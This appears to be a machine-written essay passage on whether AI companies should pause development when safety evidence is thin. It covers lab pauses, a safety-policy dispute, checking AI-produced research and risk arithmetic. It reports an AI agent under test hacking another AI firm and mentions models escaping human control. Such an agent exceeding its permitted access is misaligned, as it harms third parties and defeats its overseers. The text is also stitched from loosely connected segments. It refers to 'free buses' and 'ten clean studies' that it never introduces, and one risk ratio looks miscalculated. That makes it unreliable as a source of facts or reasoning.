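One option is to decline to proceed, and companies sometimes do. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development of a model called Astra in August, after tests put it over the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Less than two weeks later, X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, because an agent under test had hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. Models named Astra have since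 come out, so the pause was temporary.

In both cases the company had found something alarming. Stopping is harder when the only reason is thin evidence of safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't provide enough assurance. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

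### The case against waiting for certainty

People can easily exaggerate how much of a safety assessment is impossible to check. Reading 481 million transcripts would once have been impractical, but Anthropic did a rough version of it in weeks. Agents can rerun experiments, look for errors in code and test whether a result holds under a different method. Ding and colleagues point to fields where AI discoveries are easier to trust because success depends on something other than the model's judgment, such as whether a program runs or a compound forms in a laboratory. They also describe tests that give a checkable answer to whether an AI did science.

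Nine of the 24 research systems in their survey ran in a closed loop, feeding their own results back into the next round. Only one of the nine had an independently validated check inside that loop, and it predates language-model agents. ChemCrow's developers, who built a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

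Refusing also has downsides, so the fair comparison is between using the AI and what would happen otherwise. Amodei argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so far more effectively from the frontier. He runs such a company and has an interest in believing this, but he could still be right. People who turn the AI down also have to do the work some other way, and human researchers make mistakes that nobody catches too.

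That comparison can depend heavily on the estimate of risk. The ten clean studies support a chance of disaster of either 0.02% or 2.5%, depending on an assumption that none of them tested. If refusing is worth nothing, going ahead at 0.02% is better on average than refusing unless the disaster would be about 4,100 times as bad as success would be good. At 2.5%, the limit is about 40 times. The possible harm from free buses is far below both limits, and the city can run a trial on one route. For a model that might escape human control, many people would put the harm well above 40 times the benefit, so they would refuse at 2.5% but might accept at 0.02%.
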